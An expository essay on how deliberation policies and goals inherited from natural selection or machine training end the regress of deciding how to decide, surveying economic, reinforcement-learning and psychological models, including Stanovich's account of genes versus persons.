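# Inherited Deliberation Policies and the Goals They Serve

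## The regress of deciding how to decide, and how an inherited policy ends it

A deliberation policy is the rule, explicit or built in, by which an agent decides what to think about and when to stop. People have such policies, though few could state theirs, and so do planning programs and language models that write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. An agent with limited time cannot work out its whole policy by deliberating, because that deliberation would need a policy too. One answer is that a process outside the agent's thinking, natural selection for animals and training for machines, has already fixed the policy. If so, it matters what that process selects for. Natural selection favours reproduction and training favours reward, but the person who is thinking, or who asks the machine a question, may want something else.

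### Why the question repeats

Thorstad (2022), in *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality*, uses the decision of how much to save for retirement this year to build up a regress of decisions about how to decide. At the first level, the options are sums of money. But instead of picking a sum at once, the saver could spend an evening with a spreadsheet or copy a colleague, so a full description of her choice has to include these ways of deciding. Choosing among them is another decision, and she could deliberate about that too, for example by considering whether the question deserves a spreadsheet. Each new level makes the description more complete in the same way the previous one did, and nothing in the procedure picks out a last level.

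The regress arises as soon as thinking takes time or effort. *How to Decide How to Decide How to* (Lipman, 1991) opens with an example that the statistician Leonard Savage described in 1967, in which someone must bet on a remote digit of π. Standard decision theory requires the bettor to act on everything that follows from what she knows. The digit follows from what she knows, so she ought to compute it, even if that takes more effort than the prize is worth. Savage asked whether the theory could account for the effort of thinking without paradox. In Lipman's own example, an agent chooses between $100 and an option that pays nothing if a certain 500-digit number is prime and $200 if it is not. She has all the information but still does not know which option is better. She could start testing the number, but then she has to judge how hard the test will be, whether her calculator can run it,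 and perhaps whether to buy a book of algorithms first.

Thorstad observes that the effort needed to solve the problem rises rapidly with each level, while the benefit of the added complexity soon shrinks. This would explain why nobody goes up very many levels, but it does not settle where to stop. Deciding that the next level is not worth the effort is already a judgement about the value of thinking, and making that judgement carefully takes effort too. *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (2015), which concerns programs that decide whether to spend more computation on planning, describes a similar regress in engineering, in which reasoning about how to reason about planning leads to a nested sequence of "ever-costlier reasoning problems".

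Lipman ends the regress mathematically. If the theorist extends the sequence far enough, beyond all the finite levels, it reaches a fixed point, a set of options to which a further round adds nothing, and the agent can then take the option that looks best to her. But the theorist, not the agent, works through this sequence. In *On the regress problem of deciding how to decide*, Lin asks what would make it rational for people to stop at some finite level, as they do in daily life. Philosophers have offered several answers, including weaker standards of rationality and separate standards for acts and for the deliberation behind them. An appeal to evolution or training primarily explains how the stopping comes about, which is a different question from what makes it rational.

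### What one more step of thought is worth

To say whether a policy stops too early or too late, one needs a measure. The usual one is the value of computation: the expected improvement in a decision from one more step of thought, minus the cost of that step. Write V(b) for what an agent can expect if she acts now, on her present beliefs b. A step of thought will change b into some new beliefs b′. She cannot know b′ beforehand, but she can have expectations about it. Then

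value of the step = E[V(b′)] − V(b) − λ

where λ is the price of thinking, the cost of one more step in the same units as the benefit. The stopping rule follows directly: continue while the expected gain of the next step, E[V(b′)] − V(b), exceeds λ, and otherwise act.

A step that could not change the decision has no value on this measure. *The Algorithmic Mind* (Icard, 2014) describes a driver choosing between two highways. She can estimate the traffic, try to recall any construction work, or ask herself which road she enjoys more, and some of these steps will help her more than others. If she is already heading for the fork at top speed, λ is so high that the best number of steps is zero.

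Callaway, Gul and colleagues (2017) point out in *Learning to select computations* that the one-step rule, which looks only one step ahead, is optimal when each step adds less than the one before, but otherwise stops too soon. An emergency manager with a tornado approaching may find that one simulation can never make her confident enough not to evacuate a city, while two or more could. In one of their tests, a program had to predict which of two outcomes would occur. It gained 1 point if it was right and lost 1 if it was wrong, and it could first gather up to 29 pieces of evidence, losing λ points for each. After one piece, a second can at most produce a tie, which gives no reason to switch, so the one-step rule stops there, although two more pieces might well reverse the prediction. For values of λ at which the optimal policy gathered more than one piece, a policy that the program had learned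 through practice scored 20.3% higher on average than the one-step rule.

The full definition therefore counts the gain from continuing in the best way after the next step, minus the loss from the time the whole sequence takes. Computing this exactly is intractable in most sizable problems. The regress then returns, because an agent who applied the definition in full would use up the time it was supposed to save.

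### A core that the agent does not choose

*The roots of rationality*, a preprint by Bhui, Dorst and colleagues that draws on psychology, economics, biology and philosophy, states the external answer clearly. It describes six processes that fit behaviour to its circumstances, on timescales from seconds to millions of years: thinking, learning, development, market selection, cultural evolution and genetic evolution. Bhui, Dorst and colleagues note that models in which people make the best use of limited mental resources run into the regress, because the agent must also think about how much to think. They infer that the decision system must contain "some inflexible core" that limits the recursion, and suggest that the slower processes may support it. Something rigid within a single decision can still come from a process that is flexible over a longer time. For example, an adult may always check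 a sum twice, without ever asking whether to, because of years of schooling.

Icard sketches what such a core might look like. Whenever a decision comes up, a monitor tells the agent either to think or to act. If the result is "think", the agent may consider any question, including how to think, and then the monitor runs again. The agent can therefore reason about its own reasoning at as many levels as it likes. The monitor works like a reflex, responding to a few cues such as the size of the stakes without deliberating, and it uses so few resources that the agent can ignore them. Crude rules can do quite well. In Icard's simulations, an agent using a simple function of the stakes and the resources needed for thinking did better than every agent that always thought for the same number of steps. He left testing the full architecture to later work.

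A monitor can work well with little computation because a separate process optimised it beforehand. The program that Callaway and colleagues tested had gone through 500 rounds of optimisation, each with 2,500 practice problems, before testing. *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024) applies a similar idea to text. The model generates chains of reasoning, a procedure scores and filters them to approximate the optimal policy, and the researchers then train the model further on the result. Research that Callaway and colleagues cite suggests that people also learn from experience when to think, at least partly by something like trial and error. This kind of learning moves the fixed part further back, to a standard of success that the learner did not choose by the same learning.

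Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues think theorists ask too much of this kind of answer. They examined three proposals for keeping cognition computationally manageable, all of which appeal to evolution, and argue that each only moves the intractable problem to evolution. A good policy may be as hard for selection to find as for the agent. This is a serious objection to the claim that inherited policies are optimal, but a weaker one to the claim that they end the regress, since any rule that stops will end it, even a poor one. An inherited policy may therefore serve nobody's goals particularly well.

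Even if the outside process succeeded in shaping a good policy, the policy may serve goals other than the agent's own. When someone designs an agent, Icard writes, the utilities in the model derive from what the designer wants the agent to accomplish, and so does every claim about what the agent ought to do. That is harmless for a planning program, which has no wants of its own, but a person does have wants. A person's policy was shaped by natural selection, which is an outer optimizer, meaning a process outside the agent's own deliberation that shapes the policy. Natural selection is not a designer and has no wants, but it has an outer criterion, the thing it selects for, which is reproductive fitness. For a language model, the outer optimizer is training and the outer criterion is the training reward. Economists study similar arrangements with principal-agent models, in which one party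 sets the terms and another acts.

### Inheriting someone else's price

An invented example shows how much this can matter. An agent faces a question on which a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong answer 0. After n steps of thought, the chance of a right answer is 1 − 0.5^n, so each step halves the remaining chance of error. Because the returns diminish steadily, the one-step rule is optimal. The last two columns give the chance of a right answer minus the total penalty for thinking.

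| Steps | Gain from this step | Chance of a right answer | Net at λ = 0.01 | Net at λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.490 | 0.400 |
| 2 | 0.250 | 0.750 | 0.730 | 0.550 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.875 | 0.845 | **0.575** |
| 4 | 0.063 | 0.938 | 0.898 | 0.538 |
| 5 | 0.031 | 0.969 | 0.919 | 0.469 |
| 6 | 0.016 | 0.984 | **0.924** | 0.384 |
| 7 | 0.008 | 0.992 | 0.922 | 0.292 |

With a penalty of 0.01 per step, it is best to stop after 6 steps, because the seventh would gain only 0.008. With a penalty of 0.1, it is best to stop after 3.

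Now suppose the agent's own deduction for each step of thinking is 0.1, while the policy it inherits assumes 0.01. Perhaps the outer criterion counts only the energy that thinking burns, and the agent also minds losing the evening. The agent thinks for 6 steps and nets about 0.38 by its own measure, a third less than the 0.575 it could have had. Yet the policy is optimal by the outer criterion, under which 6 steps net 0.924, more than any other number of steps. The agent also gets the right answer 98% of the time, against 87.5% under a policy of its own, so anyone who looked only at its answers would call the inherited policy an improvement.

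The opposite error does less harm in this example. An agent whose own λ is 0.01 but which inherits 0.1 stops after 3 steps and nets 0.845 instead of 0.924. That asymmetry depends on the numbers chosen. More generally, λ is the ratio of the burden of a step to the value of a right answer. If a step is equally burdensome by both standards, but a right answer counts ten times as much by the outer criterion as by the agent's own, the agent's λ is ten times the outer one. A disagreement about how much a question matters therefore has the same effect on thinking time as a disagreement about how burdensome thinking is.

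Bhui and colleagues warn of proxy failure. A fast process often responds to a proxy for the overall objective of its system, because nothing in the system can measure that objective directly. The proxy can then diverge from the objective. For instance, reward driven by dopamine can favour addictive behaviour over the organism's long-term wellbeing and fitness. Higher-level pressures can also override lower-level interests, as when selection for extravagant traits that attract mates compromises the individual's survival. Neither example is about how long anyone thinks, but the warning extends easily to deliberation. If a slower process supplies λ, that λ did well by the slower process's criterion, which will match the agent's own only by luck or because they share an interest.

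A divergence of criteria is a difference between what the outer criterion favours and what the agent's goals favour that exists even in the environment that shaped the policy. Showing that a habit of thought harms the agent's goals is not enough to establish one, because selection and training both produce plain errors, and an error that serves neither the outer criterion nor the agent is no evidence that the two differ. There must also be some reason to believe that the habit served the outer criterion while harming the agent's goals.

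An inherited policy can also fail because the world has changed since it formed. Bhui and colleagues mention children from hostile homes, whose heightened detection of threat lasts long after they move to another household, and customs that stop working when people migrate. In the invented example, the outer price and the agent's price might both have been 0.01 when the policy took shape, and both might later have risen to 0.1. The agent would again think for 6 steps and net 0.38, so the cause can't be inferred from the size of the loss. Returning the agent to its old environment would remove a loss caused by a changed world, but not one caused by a divergence of criteria, which was there from the start.

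## Models in which evolution or a designer chooses the agent's goals

In most principal-agent models, an employer designs a contract for a worker who already has her own goals. A few economists and computer scientists have studied a version in which the principal chooses the agent's goals. The principal has a criterion F, such as the number of surviving offspring or the score a programmer cares about. It gives the agent a utility function U, and the agent does whatever she expects will yield the most U, given her information and her limits in processing it. The problem is to find the U that leads to the best behaviour by the standard of F. For most agents with such limits, F itself is not the best choice of U.

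When the principal is natural selection, mutation produces agents with different utility functions, and the functions that lead agents to leave more descendants become more common. In simple environments, the population ends up with the utility function that maximises expected fitness, so theorists can solve for that function directly without modelling how it evolved.

### Why a taste for food helps an agent who reasons badly

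In *Information, evolution and utility*, Samuelson and Swinkels (2006) start with an agent who faces one opportunity, such as a chance to eat something risky. She survives long enough to reproduce with probability p if she accepts and q if she refuses. She knows neither probability, but she receives a signal about each and uses the same rule to turn both signals into estimates. A flawless reasoner would treat the signals differently if one were much more reliable than the other, but this agent cannot.

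Reproducing gives her a utility of 1, and the act of eating gives her a utility of y, which may be zero. Let δ be her estimate of p minus her estimate of q. She eats whenever

y + δ > 0

whereas for the sake of fitness she should eat whenever p is greater than q.

If y = 0, she cares only about reproducing and eats only as a means to it. Samuelson and Swinkels prove that this is the best setting for an agent who interprets her signals correctly. She will still make mistakes, but only because she lacks information, and no taste can make up for that. If she misinterprets her signals, the best y satisfies

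E[p − q | δ = −y] = 0

Her taste for eating should be just strong enough that she is undecided when eating and refusing really are equally good on average.

In one of the paper's examples, p is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the agent observes it exactly. The true q is always 1/3, but her signal about it is pure noise, also uniform between 0 and 1. She takes both signals at face value. When they are equal, p averages 1/2, so eating has a real advantage of 1/6 that she does not see. An agent who cares only about reproducing succeeds 50% of the time, while one with the best taste for eating, y = 1/3, succeeds 52.5% of the time. If she knew q, she would succeed 55.6% of the time. The taste therefore recovers a little under half of the success she loses through poor information about refusing.

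Samuelson and Swinkels argue that selection can adjust tastes much more easily than it can improve reasoning. If some agents like carrots slightly more than others, selection can favour the ones whose choices work out best, however complicated the reason that carrots are good for them. Finding a brain with innate knowledge of vitamin A and its effects on reproduction would take a far larger search. Nor could an individual learn by trial and error which nutrients lead to healthy births quickly enough for the knowledge to be useful. In the example, some other rule for reading the signals would make y = 0 optimal, but only for one value of q, and real agents face many. The argument does depend on agents using the same rule across these values. Samuelson and Swinkels admit that nobody literally uses one rule for everything, but they think it obvious that human information processing is coarse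 compared with the range of situations people face.

The best y also depends on borderline cases rather than on averages. If the true advantage of an act is a + bδ on average, with a and b both positive, the best y is a/b. The less the agent's estimates tell her about the truth, the smaller b is and the larger y becomes, until her beliefs hardly affect what she does. Samuelson and Swinkels suggest blinking as an example. People can partly control it, but the urge overrides them within seconds, presumably because they are unlikely to have reliable information that not blinking is a good idea. Their agent does not decide how long to think, but y determines how strong a conclusion must be to change her behaviour, so thinking is of little use when y is very large.

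Their account of fear works in a similar way. Suppose that crossing a snake-infested swamp is fatal once in 1,000 times and otherwise uneventful, while eating a poisonous mushroom is fatal twice in 1,000 times and otherwise makes the eater ill. The mushroom is more dangerous per attempt, but someone who wrongly believes it is safe will probably fall ill, realise the mistake and stop, while someone who wrongly believes the swamp is safe will keep crossing it until a snake bites her. Selection should therefore favour a fear of snakes that persists even in people who have heard that the swamp is safe.

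### Temptation without a changed world

Samuelson and Swinkels compare a steak that must be hunted with one already on the grill. They suppose that the dangers of hunting change often and that a hunter can observe them, so her beliefs about them are fairly trustworthy. Her beliefs about famine are less so, because several years of plenty are weak evidence about the next. Her fitness is therefore greater if her own judgement counts for more when she considers a hunt than when she considers eating what is in front of her. Evolution cannot arrange this with a single taste for steak. If the taste is strong, she will go on hunts she rightly thinks are dangerous, and if it is weak, she will pass up food within reach.

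Their solution is to attach a utility z to refusing an option that is visibly present. Suppose refusing always gives a 1/2 chance of success, the agent's signal about that chance is noise, and she observes p exactly. For the hunt, p lies between 1/8 and 1, and for the steak on the grill, between 3/8 and 3/4. The averages are equal, but the hunt's prospects vary more, so knowing them is worth more. The utility of eating should exceed that of refusing by 1/8 for the hunt and 3/8 for the grill. Since the taste for steak, y, is the same in both cases, y = 1/8 and z = −1/4.

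An agent with these utilities loses a quarter of the value of reproducing whenever she refuses an available steak, even though refusing it gives her the same chance of success as not hunting. She may therefore avoid a steakhouse even if she is certain she would order a salad there.

Samuelson and Swinkels argue that temptation can involve a conflict even without the mismatch between old desires and modern abundance that many accounts blame. In their model, the desire that is best for fitness in the environment that shaped it still makes some of the agent's correct decisions there unpleasant. This is close to a divergence of criteria, since returning the agent to her ancestral environment would not remove the conflict. However, the evidence is only theoretical, and the paper contains no data on whether human temptations arose in this way. One of its examples also reverses the usual pattern,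 with the utilities pushing against the agent's beliefs only where her information is relatively good.

### Wanting food as well as offspring

Missing information, as well as errors of reasoning, can explain intermediate desires. In a preliminary draft, *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, Rayo and Robson (2012) consider an agent who draws the right conclusions from what she knows but lacks some relevant information. Over a long evolutionary history, selection can build in facts that stay constant, such as that fatty food is a vital source of energy. Only the individual can observe local facts, such as where the food is today.

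There are two ways to combine this information without giving her a desire for food. She could be born knowing the constant facts, and would then only need to want offspring. Or she could inherit a complete list of the right action for every local circumstance, which would make her an automaton. Rayo and Robson consider both unrealistic. The remaining possibility is that her utility function reflects the constant facts and she maximises it using her local knowledge. They prove that, under certain conditions, she then acts exactly as someone with both kinds of information would. Her utility is the number of her offspring plus a separate term for the action itself.

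In their simplest example, the agent has to match her action x to an unknown quantity, and her fitness falls with the square of the error. The inherited information points to s and her own points to t. If w is the reliability of the inherited information as a share of the total, the best action is ws + (1 − w)t, and she will choose it if her utility is

U = offspring − [w/(1 − w)] · (x − s)²

With w = 0.2, the penalty for departing from s has a weight of 0.25. With w = 0.8, the weight is 4.

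Rayo and Robson illustrate this with a hike across Baffin Island in the Canadian Arctic. Hikers worry more about polar bears than about rivers, although rivers pose the greater total danger because there are so many more of them. Hikers rarely have a good reason to approach a polar bear, so the inherited fear can be strong and fixed. But they often have good reasons to cross a river, and whether they should depends on conditions that only they can see.

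This agent estimates that she gives up some expected offspring for food, yet no other behaviour would produce more offspring on average. A desire that seems to compete with reproduction may therefore serve it, at least in the environment that shaped the desire. Modern choices are weaker evidence. Rayo and Robson mention that fertility fell as incomes rose, which fits the idea that people value things other than offspring for their own sake. But they also note that the whole mechanism may no longer be best for fitness under modern conditions, which include contraception.

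### Expecting more than one will feel

The psychologists David Schkade and Daniel Kahneman reported in 1998 that people who think about moving to California expect to be much happier there, but that its residents are no happier than anyone else. Psychologists distinguish decision utility, which drives a choice, from experienced utility, which is what the person feels afterwards. In *The evolution of decision and experienced utilities*, Robson and Samuelson (2011) ask why selection would produce two utilities that disagree.

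In this model, feelings have a maximum of 1 and a minimum of 0 because they depend on physical processes in the brain, and a person cannot reliably tell apart two options whose utilities are very close. The best use of such a limited scale is to make utility change steeply over the range of outcomes the person currently faces. Once an earlier choice has had its effect, the person faces a different range, so the steep part should move.

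The model has two periods, and in each the agent makes a choice whose result also depends on luck. When she makes her first choice, the best utility function gives 1 if her total fitness will exceed the average under the best choices, and 0 otherwise. After the first period, the standard adjusts to include the fitness she has already secured, so she feels 1 if the second period turns out better than expected and 0 if it turns out worse. Someone who moved to a wonderful place and then had a spell of bad weather can therefore go from an expected 1 to an actual 0. On average, utility turns out less extreme than the agent expected, so the model also predicts that people will exaggerate how bad an unpleasant outcome will feel.

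An agent who foresaw the shift would do worse. Robson and Samuelson describe a case in which the best gain in the second period is the same whatever she did in the first. Her expected experienced utility is 1/2 after any first choice, and if she knew this, she would have no reason to choose well in the first period. In another example, she decides how much to invest now, from 0 to 1, for a later return. If the fitness she loses now carries over fully into the second period, an agent who does not foresee the shift invests 0.5, for a total fitness of 0.5. An agent who foresees it ignores the loss and invests 1, for a total fitness of 0, which is no better than investing nothing.

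Robson and Samuelson's result affects what deliberation is worth to their agent, though they do not discuss how long she deliberates. When every first choice leads to an average experience of 1/2, weeks of weighing the options would gain her no experienced utility, even though the stakes seem real to her. As in the stopping example, an agent who values a right answer more will think for longer, and here that value comes from a feeling that will not last.

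### Rewards for machines with limits

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives numerical rewards, and gradually learns to act so as to collect more of them. The programmer usually rewards exactly what she wants done. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, treat the reward as something to search for. In symbols, which Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, set out in full, the optimal reward function for an agent A is

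r* = arg max over r in R of E[F(h)], with h drawn from the life of A(r) in an environment e, and e drawn from P

R is the set of reward functions that the agent can use, and P describes how often each environment occurs. A(r) is the agent learning with reward r, h is the history of its whole life, and F is the outer criterion by which the designer scores that history. Since R includes a reward that copies F, the optimal reward can never score worse on F than that copy. The experiments test whether it can score better.

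In the 2009 experiment, an agent lived for 75,000 steps on a grid of 36 squares with food in one corner and water in another. F counted only the steps on which the agent had just eaten, but the agent could not eat while thirsty. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions. Many of them beat every reward based on eating alone, and all of those penalized thirst. The best one made being hungry and thirsty slightly worse (−0.05) than being hungry only (−0.01). The size of the thirst penalty mattered a great deal, because when relief from thirst was too rewarding, the agent drank often and ate little.

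Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, studied how this depends on the agent's limits. In one experiment, a simulated bird searched for worms in three dead-end corridors on a grid of nine squares. Each time it ate a worm, a new one appeared at the end of one of the other two corridors. The designer wanted the bird to eat as many worms as possible. The bird could plan ahead without limit, but it could not see a worm until it reached the same square, and it kept no record of which corridors it had checked. The alternative reward had two parts, one for eating and one for taking actions the bird had not taken recently in the same place. Sorg and colleagues averaged the scores over 200 runs of 200,000 steps each.

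| Agent | Payment for eating | Payment for novelty | Worms per 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random movement | 0 | 0 | 6.0 |
| Designer's own reward | 1 | 0 | 0.009 |
| Best internal reward found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 74.5 |
| Agent that keeps track of checked corridors | – | – | 115.3 |

The bird ate about two worms in an entire run with the designer's reward, but almost 15,000 with a reward that weighted novelty far more heavily than food. That was about 65% of what an agent without the limit ate.

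Another experiment in the same corridors varied how many steps ahead the bird could plan. The bird could see the worm, and in the worst case it needed to plan 8 steps ahead. The novelty reward made no difference when the bird did not plan at all, because it then moved at random, or when it planned 8 or more steps ahead. At depths in between, the reward helped, and at some of them it helped at least as much as planning two steps further. A suitable goal can therefore partly replace deliberation, which is useful to a principal whose agent cannot deliberate for long.

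Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an agent without limits would gain nothing from a reward different from the designer's. Samuelson and Swinkels similarly concluded that it is best for a flawless reasoner to want only to reproduce. Researchers in two fields reached these views separately, which supports the general result that an agent with limits can serve its principal better with goals that differ from the principal's.

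### What an optimal principal leaves out

These models assume a principal that finds the best goals, or at least very good ones. The computer scientists could search thoroughly because they allowed only a few features in the reward and simulated each agent's life many times. Sorg and colleagues also chose features, such as novelty, that they expected to help. Natural selection had no such help, and Rich and colleagues' objection that a good design may be intractable to find applies to goals as much as to deliberation policies. Singh and colleagues answer in a footnote that their argument needs only reward functions that do better than others, not the best possible one. That is enough to explain why selection might favour a desire for water or for play, but it does not show that any particular human desire exists because it was the best for fitness. The narrow range of useful thirst penalties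 also suggests that many departures from the principal's goal would be bad for everyone.

The criterion F does not include the agent's welfare. It counts worms or descendants, and the reward the agent collects matters only through its effect on behaviour. Singh and colleagues point out that adding a constant to every reward leaves the optimal behaviour unchanged, so the same well-adapted life could consist mostly of positive rewards or mostly of negative ones. Negative rewards can also help the agent learn. In one of their experiments the agent had to open boxes to find food, and the best reward that depended only on eating gave a small negative value to every hungry step, which was nearly all of them. The agent began by expecting rewards close to zero, so whatever it tried brought slightly less reward than it expected, and it went on to explore alternatives. The program need not have felt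 anything for this to work, but if selection gave people a mild dissatisfaction for a similar reason, they would feel it even though it benefited their fitness.

Robson and Samuelson come closest to discussing welfare. Some psychologists think that people would decide better if they relied on experienced utility. Robson and Samuelson reply that in their model this could only reduce fitness, but they also see no reason why conscious beings should try to maximise fitness. They do not treat experienced utility as the true standard either, because they see little reason to single out one of the two utilities. Their model can therefore show that a person's expectations mislead her in ways that increase her fitness, but not whether she would be better off without them or whether goals she acquired this way are any less her own.

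## Genes, persons and two kinds of thinking

A person may have some of her goals because they led her ancestors to leave more descendants. In *The Robot's Rebellion* (2004), the cognitive scientist Keith Stanovich argues that she sometimes should not serve such goals. He describes people as robots that evolved to carry genes but can use analytic reasoning to rebel.

The argument uses the biologist Richard Dawkins's distinction between a replicator, the gene that gets copied, and a vehicle, the organism that carries it. A gene's "interests" are only shorthand for whatever leads to more copies of it, and a person can get what she wants without producing more copies of her genes.

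### Shared goals and separate ones

Stanovich divides goals into those that serve both the genes and the person, those that serve only the person, and those that serve only the genes. Most serve both. Being able to walk around obstacles, for example, helped people's ancestors to reproduce, and it helps people today with almost anything they want to do. *What drives the human*, Prospect's review of the book, repeats his example of sex with contraception, which serves only the person because it gives pleasure without offspring. To illustrate a goal that serves only the genes, Stanovich and the psychologist Richard West in 2000 discussed a bee that dies when it stings to protect the hive. Its hive-mates share many of its genes, so its death can help to spread them. The bee has no goals of its own that this could frustrate, but a human with a similar tendency would have a great deal to lose.

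Contraception is too recent to show that the two criteria already led to different behaviour in the environment that shaped human desires. Probability matching is a better candidate. Suppose one of two lights comes on at random in each round, the left one 70% of the time. Someone who always bets on the left wins 70% of her bets. In such experiments, rats and people tend to divide their choices in proportion to the odds. A person who bets left 70% of the time and right 30% wins only 58% (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Stanovich and West cite a demonstration by the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer that matching could still be an evolutionarily stable strategy, meaning that rare mutants who behave differently cannot displace it. If human matching evolved for that reason, the two criteria would diverge there, but the demonstration proves only that this is possible.

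### Automatic responses and the power to override them

Type 1 processing is fast and automatic, while Type 2 is slow and draws on working memory, which holds a small amount of information while people use it. Stanovich and West combined a dozen earlier theories into this division, calling the two kinds System 1 and System 2. They propose that Type 1 responses closely follow whatever increased reproduction, while Type 2 processing mainly serves the goals of the whole person and can override automatic responses that conflict with those goals.

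Their explanation is that genes can control behaviour on a short leash or a long one. Susan Blackmore's review of the book gives the example of a bacterium, whose genes may specify exactly what the cell does in given circumstances. Signals from Earth would reach a vehicle on Mars too late for engineers to steer it that way, so they gave it general goals and enough intelligence to pursue them. Animals with long, complicated lives need something similar. Selection could not give people a desire to mate with a particular person on a particular day, but it could give them a liking for sex, which they can satisfy without having children.

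The rule for overriding is a deliberation policy, since it determines when a person stops trusting her first response and starts to think. She can override too rarely or too often. Stanovich and West mention an experiment in which people encouraged to analyse their judgements made worse decisions than people who were not. They also describe emotions as cutting deliberation short. Fear of a tiger makes someone run before she has compared her options, and without such signals she would have endless outcomes to evaluate. Type 1 processing therefore helps to end the regress, but on their hypothesis selection shaped how it does so to serve reproduction.

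Stanovich and West concede that the two types of processing agree in the vast majority of everyday situations. The Metapsychology review *The Robot's Rebellion* summarizes the argument that automatic systems usually serve people by serving their genes, and that problems arise when people's goals and their genes' goals diverge. Stanovich and West think such conflicts may be rare but important, because technological societies often require people to set context aside and reason abstractly.

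### Who gives the textbook answer

Their evidence in 2000 came from tasks on which many people miss the answer that logic or statistics prescribes. They compared students' performance on these tasks with their scores on the SAT, an American university admissions test, which they used to measure cognitive ability. About 180 students took part in the first experiment and almost 530 in the second. In the table, a positive correlation means that students with higher SAT scores were more likely to give the prescribed answer or less likely to show the bias.

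| Task | What it required | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syllogisms | Judging whether a conclusion follows, even if it is unbelievable | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| Card selection | Finding the cards that could disprove a rule | 0.39 | – |
| Argument evaluation | Judging an argument apart from one's own opinion | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| Statistical reasoning | Preferring a large survey to one friend's vivid story | 0.35 | 0.38 |
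| Covariation detection | Using a table of counts to judge whether two things are related | – | 0.24 |
| Hypothesis testing | Testing one variable at a time | – | 0.22 |
| "If only" thinking | Not reacting differently because a bad outcome was easier to imagine avoiding | – | 0.21 |
| Outcome bias | Not judging a decision by how it happened to turn out | – | 0.17 |

The combined score in the second experiment had a correlation of 0.55 with the SAT, so the two shared about 30% of their variation. That is a substantial link, but other influences could also matter a good deal. In several studies, Stanovich and West found that thinking styles such as open-mindedness still predicted performance after they controlled for ability.

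The Linda problem gave a larger contrast. Linda is an outspoken philosophy graduate who cared deeply about social justice as a student. Of 150 students, 121 rated her more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. This cannot be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Those students averaged 82 points lower on the SAT than the other 29. Critics of the problem argue that in ordinary conversation "bank teller" would suggest "bank teller who is not a feminist" when the other option is "feminist bank teller". Stanovich and West accept that such habits of interpretation may have evolved because they help people read intentions and cooperate. They infer that more able students were more likely to override the habit.

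Different versions of the card task support the idea that ability matters most when the two types of processing lead to different answers. In the standard version, four cards show A, D, 3 and 7, and the rule is that a card with an A on one side has a 3 on the other. Only turning over the A or the 7 can disprove the rule, but many people choose the A and the 3, which the rule mentions. In a similar version about destinations, only 17 of 214 students were correct, and they scored 83 points higher on the SAT than the rest. When the rule was that beer drinkers must be over 21, 143 of 215 students were correct and the gap was 36 points. With a shop's rule that a manager must approve large sales, the gap was 9 points, which could easily be chance. Stanovich and West argue that with social rules like these, the automatic and analytic responses agree, so students of all abilities tend to reach the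 same answer.

One exception to the pattern was a problem about a disease that affects 1 person in 1,000 and a test that always detects it but also gives a positive result for 5% of healthy people. Someone who tests positive has just under a 2% chance of having the disease. Students who put the chance above 90% had higher SAT scores than those who put it below 10%. Stanovich and West take this as a hint that the textbook rule may not be appropriate for the problem. This makes their method rather hard to refute, since a positive correlation supports the textbook answer and a negative one counts against that answer instead of against the method. They do say such correlations are probably weak indicators, useful only along with other arguments.

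A more serious gap lies between these results and the claim about genes. The correlations show who gives the textbook answer, but the experiments did not measure whether the other answer ever increased anyone's fitness or whether the textbook answer did the students any good. Stanovich and West point out that cognitive ability correlates with success at work and avoiding harmful behaviour, which suggests that this ability helps people get what they want. Even so, a habit of reading intentions into what people say is useful to the person as well as to her genes. It fails in the Linda problem because the question does not follow the rules of ordinary conversation, which looks more like a change of environment than a conflict between what is good for her and what is good for her genes.

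### Two standards for an evolved mind

The evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby think researchers have judged human reasoning by the wrong standard. They argued in 2021 that rationality always depends on a goal. Eating charcoal is a poor way to satisfy hunger, but it makes sense for someone who has just swallowed a poison. Scientists, mathematicians and economists developed their formal methods for goals such as producing knowledge and understanding markets. The mind did not evolve to serve these goals, so Cosmides and Tooby see no reason to judge the mind by them. They consider an evolved mechanism rational if its features suit the problem it evolved to solve, given the information that hunter-gatherers had. DeKay, Haselton and Kirkpatrick, in *Reversing figure and ground in the rationality debate*, likewise hold that the mind evolved to produce adaptive inferences, whether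 or not they are logical.

Cosmides and Tooby compare some reasoning experiments to sodium street lamps. A green car looks green from noon until sunset because the visual system corrects for changes in daylight, but it looks brown under the lamps. Percentages are similarly new to the mind, whereas counts of things people have met are not. Someone who has walked past 50 trees with red fruit, 5 of them apple trees, can easily say how likely a tree with red fruit is to be an apple tree. The disease problem is also simpler when stated in counts. Out of 1,000 people, 1 has the disease and tests positive, and about 50 healthy people also test positive. Stanovich and West themselves found that stating the Linda problem in frequencies greatly reduced the difference in ability between those who got it right and those who did not.

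Stanovich and West objected to the evolutionary standard long before 2021. Their 2003 chapter is titled *Evolutionary versus instrumental goals: How evolutionary psychology misconceives human rationality*. In 2000 they wrote that perfect rationality for a bee would mean maximizing its genes' fitness, but that humans surely want more than that. Because the interests of genes and persons can differ, a definition of rationality must specify whose success it measures.

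They are right on that point. Cosmides and Tooby's standard can explain why a mechanism has its design, but a patient with a positive test wants to know whether she is ill. Cosmides and Tooby recommend counts partly because they help patients and policymakers make rational decisions about risk, so they too consider the person's present goals. But their examples weaken the evidence for a conflict between people and their genes. When someone mistakes the colour of a car under a street lamp, the error does not benefit their genes, and the same may be true of many errors in the laboratory.

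### Whether there are really two types

Several commentators on the 2000 article doubted the division between Type 1 and Type 2 processing. MacDonald and Geary argued that the abilities behind Type 2 processing, such as keeping several goals in mind, vary continuously and grow out of the same mechanisms as Type 1. Oberauer proposed a single reasoning system that relies on memory to supply relevant information. On this account, memory activates whatever a problem mentions, which usually helps but sometimes misleads, so people can make systematic errors without a second system that serves other goals. In 2021 Cosmides and Tooby still described System 1 as a mix of different processes that psychologists had grouped under one name.

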